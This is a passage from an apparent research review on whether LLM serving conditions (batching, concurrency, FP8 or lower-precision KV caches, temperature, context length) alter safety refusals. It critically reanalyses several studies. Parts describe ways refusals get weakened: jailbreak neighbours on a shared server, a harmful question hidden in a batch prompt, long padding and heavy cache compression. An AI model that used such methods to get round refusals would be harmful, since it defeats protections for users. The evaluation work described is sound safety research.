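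In an earlier version of the analysis, the type of safety training predicted a model's flip rate (p = 0.008), but three of the four training types had only one model each. The test treated hundreds of prompts as independent evidence about a training method when they were evidence about only one model. The association disappeared when the analysis included at least three models of each type and used one figure per model.

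### Can unstable wording reveal fragile models?

Output instability is the share of prompts whose answer changes, even by one character, between a single request and a batch. Across the 15 models, its correlation with the safety flip rate was 0.909, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.97. If this held generally, operators could screen for safety flips by comparing the two answers to each prompt, without a safety judge. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) derives a rule of thumb from this correlation that if more than 15% of answers change, more than 1% of safety labels can be expected to flip.

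Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. The figures for the core group also show how much one model can contribute:

| Model | Answers with changed wording | Safety labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.0% | 1.11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 0.68% |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 13.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9% | 0.43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.4% | 0.98% |
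| SmolLM2 1.7B | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1% | 0.47% |

The correlation among these seven models is 0.66, but it falls to 0.12 without Phi-3.5-mini, so instability barely predicts how the other six rank. Qwen2.5 1.5B would easily pass the 15% screen, yet it flipped nearly as many safety labels as Phi-3.5-mini. The full set of 15 models supports the screen better, since the correlation stays at 0.79 or higher when any one model is dropped. Nobody has yet tested the rule on models outside that set. For now, a high score is a good reason to test refusals in batches, but the screen isn't reliable enough to justify skipping the test.

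### Does it matter which requests share the batch?

An attacker on a shared server could send many jailbreaks, hoping that other people's requests in the same batches would get less careful answers. Banterhearts Research Lab tested this on the three original models (*Technical Report 143*, 2026). The lab ran each of 468 safety prompts alone and then with seven other prompts, which were harmless prompts, jailbreaks, a mixture, or prompts intended to draw refusals.

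The safe rate never moved by more than 1.06 points, well below the 4.7 points that the test could reliably detect. Server records confirmed that a prompt had shared a batch with its intended neighbours in only 22.1% of cases. If all the other prompts ran without those neighbours, an effect would have to reach about 21 points among the confirmed cases to move the average by 4.7. The result therefore rules out a large effect of the attack as Kadadekar carried it out, but it is much weaker evidence about prompts that do share a batch with jailbreaks.

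The jailbreak neighbours were also 47% longer than the harmless ones, at 86 tokens against 58 on average. If the two groups had produced different results, length could have been the reason. In fact, their results were nearly identical:

| Neighbours | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe |
|---|---|---|
| Seven harmless prompts | 8 | 1 |
| Seven jailbreaks | 9 | 1 |
| A mixture | 11 | 1 |
| Seven prompts intended to draw refusals | 8 | 3 |

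The workshop paper pools the top three rows and reports that 28 of 31 flips were in the unsafe direction. Adding the bottom row gives 36 of 42. Kadadekar withdrew a first version of the report because it called the result a clean null without mentioning this imbalance. The imbalance was the same whether the other prompts in the batch were harmless or jailbreaks, so their content probably isn't the cause. All four rows compare a prompt run by itself with the same prompt in a batch of eight, so batch size alone could explain the imbalance.

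The number of independent flips is probably much smaller than 31 as well. Every row uses the same answers from the prompts running alone. If a model happened to refuse a borderline prompt alone and then answered it in every batch, that prompt would count as a flip in all four rows. Only the row with mixed neighbours remains significant after a correction for four tests. The labels came from the same kind of phrase-matching software as in the three-model study, where a person rejected 73% of the candidate flips. (The workshop paper's appendix mentions a language-model judge for this study, but according to the technical report, no such judge ran.)

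Sharing a batch on a server is different from batch prompting, in which one person puts several questions into a single prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, placed one harmful question among a few harmless ones and got harmful answers 62.2% of the time, averaged over six models, three of them commercial. Without this or any other attack, the rate was below 1%. The model reads all the questions in a batch prompt as one text, whereas a server keeps the text of each request separate, so this result is not evidence that server batching weakens refusals.

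### Why do the flips lean in opposite directions?

The same three models lean one way in some of Kadadekar's experiments and the other way in others. The counts below come from the batch-size tests on a laptop GPU and the later ones on a server GPU:

| Model | Laptop GPU, unsafe / safe | Server GPU, unsafe / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 / 0 | 0 / 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 / 9 | 3 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 / 9 | 4 / 18 |
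| Total | 31 / 18 | 7 / 36 |

The laptop counts still include the five false flips, all towards unsafe. Removing them leaves a split of 26 to 18. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so the laptop total shows no clear tendency in either direction. The results for Llama 3.2 1B are much harder to attribute to chance, because all its flips went towards unsafe on the laptop and towards safe on the server GPU, although its weights were the same.

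A likely reason is that every comparison uses the model's response at batch size 1 as the baseline. Suppose rounding decides whether a model refuses a borderline prompt. If the model complies at batch size 1, the prompt can only flip towards refusal, and it may do so at all five larger batch sizes. If the model refuses at batch size 1 on another GPU, the same prompt can only flip towards compliance. A few such prompts could determine which way most of a model's flips go. For example, the 11 flips for Llama 3.2 1B on the server GPU could come from as few as four prompts.

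The imbalance in the pooled results is therefore weak evidence about batching in general. The 159 to 81 split has a reported p-value of about one in a million, but the calculation treats every flip as independent even though the same prompt can contribute up to five. Many of the flips also concern truthfulness or bias. In the core group, the report classifies 97 flips as moving between refusal and compliance, but at least half of these must come from BBQ and TruthfulQA, because AdvBench and the jailbreaks together produced only about 44 flips. A researcher would need many more borderline harmful prompts, each counted once, and more than one GPU to find out whether batching makes refusals more or less likely.

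### Switching to batch-invariant kernels

To test whether rounding causes the flips, Kadadekar took 55 prompt and batch combinations that had flipped before and reran them on an H100. With vLLM's default kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 answers changed wording. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or wording changed.

This study provides the strongest evidence about cause of the four batch studies, because it changed only the kernels and kept the model, prompts, hardware and batches the same. It also avoids the labelling problem, since the same software can't give two identical texts different labels. Rane's tests of correctness support the same conclusion.

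Kadadekar selected combinations that had already flipped on the laptop, so the 22 in 55 does not estimate how often refusals flip in general. Even among these, 33 did not flip on the H100, and 7 of the 22 that did flipped in a different direction from before. A list of fragile prompts from one GPU is therefore a poor guide to which prompts will flip on another. Some prompts that were stable on the laptop may also flip on the H100, but Kadadekar did not test for this.

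### Eight clients waiting in line

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 135* (2026) describes the programme's main concurrency experiment. The experiment ran 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B in Ollama, a popular program for serving models on personal computers. One, two, four or eight clients ran at the same time. Each client sent the same 868 prompts, waiting for an answer before sending the next one. This produced 39,060 answers in total.

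On AdvBench, the refusal rate was the same at every level of concurrency: 88% for Llama 3.2 1B, 54% for Llama 3.2 3B and 96% for Qwen2.5 3B. Average scores over all the safety tests changed by at most 0.21 points from one level to the next. Eight of nine comparisons passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. The ninth, Qwen's move from one client to two, did not pass, which the report attributes to a lack of statistical power. But Qwen's published scores on all four safety tests are identical at those two levels, so it is more likely that the software could not handle a comparison with no variation.

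However, Ollama handled the requests one at a time, so eight clients created a queue rather than a batch. The response times fit this, with the average for Qwen2.5 3B rising from 0.66 seconds with one client to 4.2 seconds with eight. *Technical Report 130*, a separate speed test of the same serving programs, found that with eight clients, each client kept only 16 to 17% of its normal speed on Ollama. Each kept 46 to 66% on vLLM and a similar program called TGI, which process requests together.

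The experiment shows that waiting in a queue doesn't change refusals. This is expected, because a request that runs by itself goes through the same calculation however long it has waited. An evaluator who tests a model on Ollama in this setup can therefore run several clients to save time. The result doesn't extend to vLLM, where more clients usually mean larger batches, and *Technical Report 135* explicitly warns against applying it there. The headline advice in *Conclusive Report 134-137*, to "scale freely" without any safety testing of concurrency changes, omits this warning and goes well beyond the evidence.

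A smaller experiment in the three-model study has the same limitation. Kadadekar tested each of three levels of weight precision with one, four and eight concurrent clients on Ollama and found that, at a given precision, safety scores were identical regardless of the number of clients. The prompts could reveal a large change, since compressing the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 8 bits to 2 lowered its safe rate from 80% to 20%. But the server again appears to have processed requests one at a time, so the experiment could not show whether compression and batching interact.

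### Why comparing providers doesn't settle the question

Independent tests of refusals under server load are scarce. Sending the same harmful prompts to several companies that host the same model, some busier than others, would not isolate the effect of load, because the companies also differ in ways that can affect refusals far more than a rounding error.

The main finding of *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted open models, is that a model's name does not identify the service a customer receives. It also lists context limits, safety wrappers and quantization among the things that vary between providers. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives specific cases. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not apply that filter. Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves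 the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Of the seven hosting providers in the sample, only Together AI published the precision for each model.

If two providers refused different prompts, the cause could be a filter, numerical precision or server load, and an outsider could rarely tell which. A better test would send the same borderline prompts repeatedly to one model at one provider, during both quiet and busy hours. The researcher would still need the provider's records to know the batch sizes, because customers can't see how many other requests share the GPU.

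## Does the effect of a compressed cache depend on how the model is served?

Nobody has shown that batch size, prefix caching or temperature changes how an FP8 cache affects refusals. Kadadekar tested all three on small models and concluded that the cache slightly raises over-refusal in one model family, Qwen, whatever the serving conditions. The difference between families looks real, but the evidence about serving conditions is much weaker than the conclusion implies. Xu and colleagues also found a far larger effect, a loss of refusals, in a bigger Qwen model.

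### One change of setting, then three batch sizes

*KV-Cache Quantization x Safety* (Kadadekar, 2026) first varied only the precision of the cache. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B each answered 1,003 prompts in vLLM at temperature zero, once with a 16-bit cache and once with an FP8 cache, while the weights stayed at 16 bits. The prompts included 518 that tested safety through plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that invite a stereotype or a misconception. The rest were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science. Further phases varied the batch size, lengthened the context and staged five-turn conversations, for a total of 24,054 answers.

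In the main comparison, 80 safety labels flipped towards unsafe and 65 towards safe. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. None of the three models changed significantly. The pooled odds ratio for an unsafe answer was 1.05 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.23), calculated as if the answers under the two caches came from different prompts. The matched-pairs formula, which Kadadekar used in the later studies, gives 1.23 for the same 145 flips (interval 0.89 to 1.71).

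About one safety label in eleven flipped. Many of these flips may be false, because pattern-matching software assigned the labels. The batch studies used similar software, and a human reader rejected most of the candidate flips it found.

The only significant change in the main comparison was in Qwen's multiple-choice answers (p = 0.0018), so the FP8 cache seems to disturb this model generally rather than its refusals in particular. Qwen's safe rate also fell by 6.0 points on the 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench. Kadadekar notes that the study can't rule out a real drop, since 100 prompts leave a wide uncertainty interval.

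The batch phase repeated the comparison at batch sizes of 1, 4 and 8. At batch size 8, the pooled odds ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.83 to 1.21), and tests for an interaction between cache and batch size gave p-values of 0.98 and 0.998 for the two models tested. These were probably the two Llama models, with Qwen left out. The phase produced 12,036 answers, which matches two models answering 1,003 prompts at three batch sizes with two caches, and the context and conversation phases report results only for the Llama models. So this phase probably can't show whether batch size matters for Qwen, the family that later turned out to be sensitive.

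The p-values are also less reassuring than they look. Kadadekar used a two-way analysis of variance, which in its standard form assumes every answer comes from a different prompt. Here every condition uses the same prompts, so the averages differ far less than they would with independent samples, which pushes the p-values towards 1. With 518 safety prompts per condition and a safe rate near 80%, such a test would reliably detect only an interaction of about 10 points or more between batch 1 and batch 8.

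### The same comparison on standard prompt sets

A result from a home-made mixture of prompts might not hold on the sets other researchers use, so Kadadekar repeated the comparison with HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, keeping the same models, software version and settings. Of 3,537 pairs, 12 flipped towards unsafe and 15 towards safe, a ratio of 0.81 with an interval from 0.38 to 1.70. The report on the later pilot prints this ratio with the first study's interval, 0.90 to 1.23. All 12 combinations of model and prompt set passed the 3-point equivalence test, but six contained no flips because every model refused every prompt in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT with either cache.

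The flip rate fell from 9.3% in the first study to 0.8% in this one, with the same models and cache formats. Kadadekar had changed both the prompts and the labelling method, adding two language models as judges, so either change could be responsible. Whatever the cause, it affected the flip rate much more than anything about the server did.

### Six serving states

The next experiment was a star-shaped factorial, which compared the two caches at a baseline and then with one serving factor changed at a time. *The Serving-State Safety Factorial* describes the pilot, which used three models and up to 100 prompts from each set. The larger run added Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3 mini and used all 450 XSTest prompts.

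| Study | Models | Matched pairs | Flips to unsafe / to safe | Matched-pairs ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison, mixed prompts | 3 | 1,554 | 80 / 65 | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| Standard prompt sets | 3 | 3,537 | 12 / 15 | 0.81 (0.38 to 1.70) |
| Factorial, pilot | 3 | 7,010 | 17 / 6 | 2.69 (1.09 to 6.62) |
| Factorial, larger run | 5 | 20,754 | 87 / 46 | 1.88 (1.32 to 2.69) |

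All 23 flips in the pilot occurred on XSTest and in the two Qwen models. Llama 3.2 3B had none. In the larger run, none of the 8,976 pairs from the three harmful sets flipped, and all 133 flips were again on XSTest, where "unsafe" nearly always means refusing a harmless question. The families went in different directions:

| Family | Flips to unsafe | Flips to safe | Ratio (95% interval) | Change on XSTest, in points |
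|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, two models | 79 | 20 | 3.88 (2.39 to 6.30) | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2, two models | 7 | 15 | 0.48 (0.20 to 1.16) | +0.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 11 | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.72) | +0.4 |

(The Llama and Phi-3 counts follow from the published ratios and net changes. The last column assumes that each model contributed the same number of XSTest pairs.)

Speculative decoding was meant to be a seventh state, but it ran in neither version. After the pilot, Kadadekar blamed a shortage of GPU memory. The log from the larger run showed that vLLM had rejected outdated command options, which a small edit to the launch script would fix. The star also did not vary concurrency or context length. Operators often adopt an FP8 cache to hold more or longer requests, as Cloudflare did, so those factors tend to change along with the cache.

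### Why Kadadekar calls it a Qwen effect

Kadadekar interprets the larger run as showing an effect confined to the Qwen family, with no interaction between cache compression and serving state. Qwen supplied 79 of the 87 flips towards unsafe. The interval around the pooled ratio includes 1 if either Qwen model is left out, but stays above 1 if any single serving state is left out, so no one state is producing the effect. The average change across all models and prompt sets was within 0.17 points of zero in every state. The largest gap between the highest and lowest change in any cell was 2.99 points, just inside the 3 points that Kadadekar allows before calling a difference an interaction. An operator who accepts this interpretation would note a little extra over-refusal for Qwen and not retest at each batch size.

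The claim that the effect depends on model family is well supported. Qwen's flips split 79 to 20, while the other three models' split 8 to 26. Even if every prompt that flipped did so in all six states, leaving only about 22 independent flips, a contrast this large would arise by chance at most about 3% of the time. Qwen had also stood out in the pilot, although the larger run reused both Qwen models and probably many of the same prompts.

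A larger number of borderline prompts can't explain the contrast by itself, because it would produce more flips in both directions, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's flips went mostly one way. Qwen did give the wrong response under both caches more often, on 37.2% of XSTest pairs compared with 26.9% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the more affected model changed between the two runs. In the pilot, the 3B model produced 13 of the 17 flips towards unsafe, while the 1.5B model had 4 towards unsafe and 3 towards safe. The pilot report therefore attributes the effect to the 3B model. In the larger run, the 1.5B model had the bigger net loss, 34 pairs against 25, so an operator following the pilot's advice would have watched the less affected model more closely.

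Kadadekar also describes the effect as smaller than one percentage point, but that is true only after averaging over prompt sets where no change could be seen. In the pilot, Qwen2.5 3B lost 3.30 points on XSTest at temperature 0.7. The published summary for that model and state is −0.825 because it averages XSTest with three sets that each contributed zero. In the larger run, the two Qwen models lost about 1.4 and 1.1 points on XSTest alone. Those losses are still small, but an operator whose users ask innocent questions about killing processes or weeds should plan with the XSTest figures rather than the average.

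### Can the spread rule out an interaction?

The gap between the highest and lowest cells depends heavily on how many prompts each cell contains. In the pilot, an XSTest cell had about 90 pairs and, on average, 1.3 flips. If the cache had no effect and each flip were equally likely to go either way, the highest and lowest of the 18 XSTest cells would still typically differ by about 4.6 points. The pilot's gap was 4.42 points, which exceeded the 3-point limit but was no more than chance would typically produce.

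In the larger run the cells had about 390 pairs and 4.4 flips each, and the same calculation gives a spread of about 2.2 points. The observed spread of 2.99 is somewhat wider, as expected if Qwen does differ from Phi-3 and Llama. So the result moved from one side of the limit to the other largely because Kadadekar used more prompts. It was also very close to the limit, and one more flip towards unsafe in the lowest cell would have raised the spread to about 3.2 points, which is a serving interaction by Kadadekar's own criterion.

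The average for each serving state combines Qwen's losses with the gains in Llama and Phi-3, and including the three harmful sets dilutes the result. The averages could therefore stay near zero even if Qwen's loss doubled from one state to another.

### Does a higher temperature make it worse?

The pilot's strongest hint of an interaction involves temperature. At temperature zero, 9 flips were towards unsafe and 6 towards safe. At 0.7 and 1.0 combined, all 8 flips were towards unsafe. If all 23 flips were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a table at least this lopsided about 6% of the time.

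The flips almost certainly aren't independent. Qwen2.5 3B had 2 flips to unsafe and none to safe in one of the four greedy states, and 2 to unsafe and 1 to safe in each of the other three, which looks like the same two or three prompts flipping each time. The 15 greedy flips could come from as few as five prompts, and the 8 at higher temperatures could also come from five. The comparison would then be between splits of 3 to 2 and 5 to 0, and a difference that large would not be unusual.

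Kadadekar's synthesis does not break down the larger run's flips by serving state, but its other figures allow a partial reconstruction. Removing temperature 0.7 lowers the pooled ratio from 1.88 to 1.675, and the average change in that state was −0.164 points. These figures imply about 18 flips towards unsafe and 5 towards safe at temperature 0.7, and 69 and 41 in the other five states. A difference this large between temperature 0.7 and the other states would occur by chance roughly one time in five, even if the flips were independent. The larger run therefore doesn't strengthen the hint from the pilot, but it doesn't rule it out either.

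The reconstruction also shows that the loss isn't limited to higher temperatures. Over all states, a net 41 pairs moved towards unsafe, including about 13 at temperature 0.7 and about one at the baseline. Temperature 0.7 had the largest average loss, so temperature 1.0 can't account for much more than another 13. At least about 14 must therefore have come from the states with batch 8, batch 32 and prefix caching, all at temperature zero. Kadadekar nonetheless places the over-refusal "specifically on the temperature axes". If that were right, it would be a serving interaction, which would contradict the conclusion that there is none.

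A direct test needs the cache's effect on each XSTest prompt at the baseline and at temperature 0.7, which the larger run already recorded. With about 2% of pairs flipping, the 95% interval for the average difference across the two Qwen models would be roughly ±1.4 points, narrow enough to exclude a 3-point interaction but not a 1-point one. Above temperature zero, the test should also include a second run with the 16-bit cache and a different random seed, to measure how many flips sampling alone produces.

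### How firm is the zero on harmful prompts?

Kadadekar's most confident claim is that an FP8 cache does not change refusals of harmful requests in any serving state tested. But the 8,976 pairs supporting this claim repeat only about 299 prompts.

The pilot's labels are also hard to reconcile with the reported agreement between judges. Every answer to a harmful prompt counted as safe, and when two judges give nearly every answer the same label, Cohen's kappa should be close to zero, as it was on StrongREJECT in the previous study. Yet *The Serving-State Safety Factorial* reports kappas of 0.71 on HarmBench, 0.79 on JailbreakBench and 0.76 on StrongREJECT. For kappas that high, both judges must have put a fair number of answers, and mostly the same ones, in some other category.

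The judges may simply have chosen among several labels, such as full and partial refusal, that the scoring software then merged into "safe". Otherwise, the software may have scored some compliant answers as refusals. The perfect score is surprising either way, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 82% on HarmBench in the previous study. Reading a few dozen of the answers that both judges put in the minority category would settle which explanation is right, and the claim of zero flips depends on the answer.

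### Eleven models at lower precision

Xu and colleagues compressed caches much further, down to 2 bits, in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, they simulated the compression by rounding each key and value and converting it back before the model used it. Their main measure, the conditional flip rate, is the share of requests refused with a 16-bit cache that the model answers with the compressed one. WildGuard, a language model, labelled the answers. Two people labelled 200 of them without knowing the configuration and agreed with WildGuard 94% of the time.

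| Model | Bits at which refusals collapse | Refusals that flipped (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% at 2 bits |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 98.4% at 2 bits |

These results agree with Kadadekar's finding that Qwen models can be unusually sensitive to cache compression, but they also show that model family doesn't reliably predict sensitivity. Qwen2.5 7B collapsed at 6 bits, whereas the 72B version kept nearly all its refusals on HarmBench at 4 bits. A certificate that covers all Qwen models based on tests at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters could be wrong about either the 7B or the 72B model.

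Ordinary quality checks may miss a loss of refusals. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. A model can also refuse more harmless prompts while becoming less safe. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, but answered more than half of the unsafe ones it used to refuse.

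Temperature made little difference in these tests. Xu and colleagues reran four models at a temperature of 0.6, each with three random seeds. The average flip rate went from 15.2% to 15.6% for Mistral, from 90.5% to 89.8% for Qwen, from 0.8% to 1.0% for Llama, and from 91.8% to 87.2% for Gemma. These results modestly support treating the cache's effect as a property of the model. However, they cover harmful requests under severe compression, while Kadadekar's temperature question is about borderline harmless prompts.

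### Why some models lose their refusals first

The diagnostic that Xu and colleagues propose rests on how a compressor chooses its rounding steps. A key or value vector consists of many numbers, and each position in it is a channel. If a whole layer shares one scale, the widest channel determines the step for all of them:

step = R / (2^b − 1)

where R is the range of the widest channel and *b* the number of bits. Take a 3-bit cache in which the widest channel has a range of 70. The step is 70 / 7 = 10. If the model's tendency to refuse depends on a channel whose values range over only 3 units, almost everything in it rounds to the same number. With a scale of its own, that channel would have a step of 3 / 7, or about 0.43, and most of the information would survive. But if refusal depends on the widest channel itself, a separate scale changes nothing.

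To find out which case applies, the researchers compress one layer at a time and pick the layer that flips the most refusals. They then compress it in two ways, with one shared scale and with a scale for each channel, and compute

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)

If separate scales cut the flip rate from 40% to 10%, the reduction is 75%. A large reduction suggests giving each group of 64 channels its own scale, a low-overhead repair, while a small one suggests keeping the sensitive layers at 16 bits. The researchers also count the sensitive layers, because repairing one helps little if the damage is spread over thirty.

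The reduction was 100% for Gemma 2 9B and 54.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. Using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels cut Gemma's flip rate at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%, but cut Qwen's at 4 bits only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Most of Qwen's weakness was in its first layer, and compressing that layer alone to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals. Keeping the first two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits lowered its flip rate to 1.9%.

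Xu and colleagues report that the diagnostic pointed in the right direction for all nine of their main models. This test is fairly generous, since the recommended repair recovered anywhere from 52% to 98% of the lost refusals in eight models, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B, had lost only about four. Their account is more convincing as an explanation of why models differ, because it predicts which repair fails as well as which one works. In this account, the damage depends on the model and the compression method, and server load plays no role. They did not apply the diagnostic to Qwen2.5 1.5B or 3B, so attributing Kadadekar's over-refusal results to the same weakness would be a guess.

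### E4M3 against E5M2

Xu and colleagues also tested a real server, running Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, with 100 AdvBench prompts and both common FP8 formats. Both formats use one bit for the sign. E4M3 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, while E5M2 uses five and two. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 can therefore store every whole number but E5M2 only the even ones, so 11.3 becomes 11 in E4M3 and 12 in E5M2.

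| Cache format | Refusal rate | Refusals that flipped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | n/a |
| E4M3 | 93% | 7 of 99, or 7.1% (3.5% to 13.9%) |
| E5M2 | 69% | 30 of 99, or 30.3% (22.1% to 40.0%) |

The loss of digits is a likelier cause than large numbers exceeding the format's maximum, because E5M2 covers a much wider range of values than E4M3 and should have done better if range were the problem. The label "FP8" therefore doesn't describe a configuration fully enough for an operator.

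Kadadekar used E4M3 throughout, so the 30.3% figure doesn't contradict the factorial, but the 7.1% figure seems to. At that rate, each of Kadadekar's small Qwen models would have shown about 21 flips on 299 harmful prompts in a single serving state, but they showed none in any of six serving states.

The choice of metric can't explain this. The conditional flip rate ignores flips towards refusal, so it looks worse than the net change when flips go both ways. But both measures are zero when there are no flips, and the net change on the E4M3 server was still a loss of 6 points. Background noise isn't a good explanation either, because Kadadekar's batch tests on three small models produced no confirmed flips on AdvBench. However, nobody has measured the noise floor for Qwen2.5 7B on the E4M3 server.

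Differences in prompts and labels are more likely to explain why the results differ. The factorial left out AdvBench, the set on which Xu and colleagues saw the loss. In the first FP8 study, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 6.0 points on 100 AdvBench prompts, the same net loss that Xu and colleagues measured in the 7B model. The match may be a coincidence, since both samples are small and Kadadekar's labels came from the less reliable software. Still, it is the closest comparison available between the two groups' work. The match also makes the doubt about the factorial's labels more important, because a scoring fault on harmful prompts would hide this kind of loss.

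Model size could also matter, since none of Kadadekar's FP8 tests went above 3.8 billion parameters. Sensitivity does not simply rise with size, as the 72B Qwen shows, but the 7B model may have a weakness in its first layer that the smaller ones lack. The groups also used different GPUs and versions of vLLM (0.13.0 and 0.19.1). Separating these explanations would require running Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on both AdvBench and HarmBench, with one server version and one set of judges. The 7B model would also need to be run at several batch sizes to test the effect of server load, because Xu and colleagues did not vary load, and Kadadekar compared the two caches at different batch sizes only in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

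## Do safety results hold as the context grows longer?

Safety results often don't hold as the context grows longer. In some models, surrounding a harmful request with tens of thousands of tokens of other text changes the refusal rate by 35 points or more. The rate can rise or fall, depending on the model. By comparison, batching changed fewer than 1% of safety labels in the test of 15 small models. Little is known about whether an FP8 cache adds to the change, because the main experiment on that question stopped at 2,048 tokens.

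### Three meanings of context length

People use "context length" to mean the maximum number of tokens the server allows, the number of tokens in the model's input, or, more loosely, where a request sits and what surrounds it. Raising the maximum doesn't change the input, but adding tokens or moving the request does.

Batch size can affect a refusal only through rounding error, but a longer prompt can also affect it through what the model learned in training. For example, the model may have seen few refusals at the end of very long texts, or it may treat a request in the middle of a novel as part of the story. If refusals fall as the context grows, rounding error is therefore only one possible cause.

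To vary length, researchers add padding, which is text that isn't part of the request. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, compared four kinds:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- Wikipedia articles related to the harmful task
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Padding made of random tokens is easy to reproduce but doesn't resemble anything a user would send. A related article might help the model do the task or make it more cautious. Some of the other task descriptions used as padding were harmful, so a model that refused could have been reacting to them.

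The type and position of the padding both affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, less often when it was random tokens, and least often when it was other tasks. Performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it, possibly because the task was then close to the model's answer. A claim that a model is safe at 100,000 tokens is therefore incomplete without a description of what those tokens were and where the request appeared among them.

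The number of tokens can be uncertain because models split text differently. Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted the random padding for only one of their four models, so the other three may have received somewhat more or fewer tokens than intended.

### Two Llama models, up to 2,048 tokens

In *Technical Report 145*, the first of the FP8 cache studies, Kadadekar (2026) put 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of harmless padding before each of 250 safety prompts. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B answered every prompt at every length once with each cache, at temperature zero, giving 4,000 answers in total. The sweep did not include Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the table, a positive difference means the model was safer with the FP8 cache.

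| Padding, in tokens | 1B, 16-bit | 1B, FP8 | Difference | 3B, 16-bit | 3B, FP8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 45.6% | 46.4% | +0.8 | 66.8% | 66.2% | −0.6 |
| 512 | 40.4% | 43.4% | +3.0 | 71.0% | 67.6% | −3.4 |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 37.4% | +0.8 | 67.8% | 72.6% | +4.8 |
| 2,048 | 33.2% | 33.6% | +0.4 | 75.8% | 76.6% | +0.8 |

Context length had a much larger effect than the cache. With the 16-bit cache, going from 256 to 2,048 tokens lowered the 1B model's safe rate by 12.4 points and raised the 3B model's by 9.0. The two changes differ by 21.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both models are Llama 3.2, so an operator couldn't predict the effect of length from the model family alone. Kadadekar suggests, without testing either idea, that the larger model uses the extra text to settle into a tone in which it refuses more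 reliably, and that the smaller one struggles to keep track of a long prompt.

Some of the effect may come from having any padding at all. Without padding, the 1B model was safe on about 59% of prompts, averaged over the same five types. The first 256 tokens of padding therefore seem to have lowered the safe rate by about 13 points, as much as the next 1,792 did. The comparison is rough because the padded test used only 50 prompts of each type, and for some types these may have been harder than average. Two of the five types concern stereotypes and misconceptions, so a lower safe rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals.

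At 2,048 tokens, both models were slightly safer with the FP8 cache than with the 16-bit one. If rounding errors built up as the cache filled, FP8 should have become steadily less safe by comparison. Kadadekar's tests for an interaction between cache and length gave p-values of 0.97 for the 1B model and 0.54 for the 3B. These tests probably share a flaw with the study's batch-size tests, which treated repeated prompts as new ones.

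A matched-pairs calculation better shows what the data can rule out. If 6% of labels flipped at each length, as they did for these two models in the study's main comparison, the 95% interval for the change in the cache's effect between 256 and 2,048 tokens would be about ±4.4 points. That would rule out a large build-up over this range but not a loss of 3 points.

In the 3B model, the difference swung from −3.4 points at 512 tokens to +4.8 at 1,024. Kadadekar attributes the swing to sampling noise, but under the same assumption that only 6% of labels flipped, it would be more than three standard errors wide. Either many more labels flipped once the prompts had padding, or the cache had a different effect at the two lengths. The swing disappears at 2,048 tokens, so it isn't a build-up of error, but it could still be an interaction between the cache and context length. The flip counts for each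 length would help determine which explanation is right.

These lengths are far shorter than the contexts services now offer. A window of 128,000 tokens is about 60 times as long as the longest padding here, and Kadadekar notes that many services run at 8,000 to 32,000. Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), dated 28 May, lists FP8 caches in long contexts as "uncovered". The programme had planned but not run a study of them, *Technical Report 150*, and no results seem to have appeared since.

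### Harmful requests inside long documents

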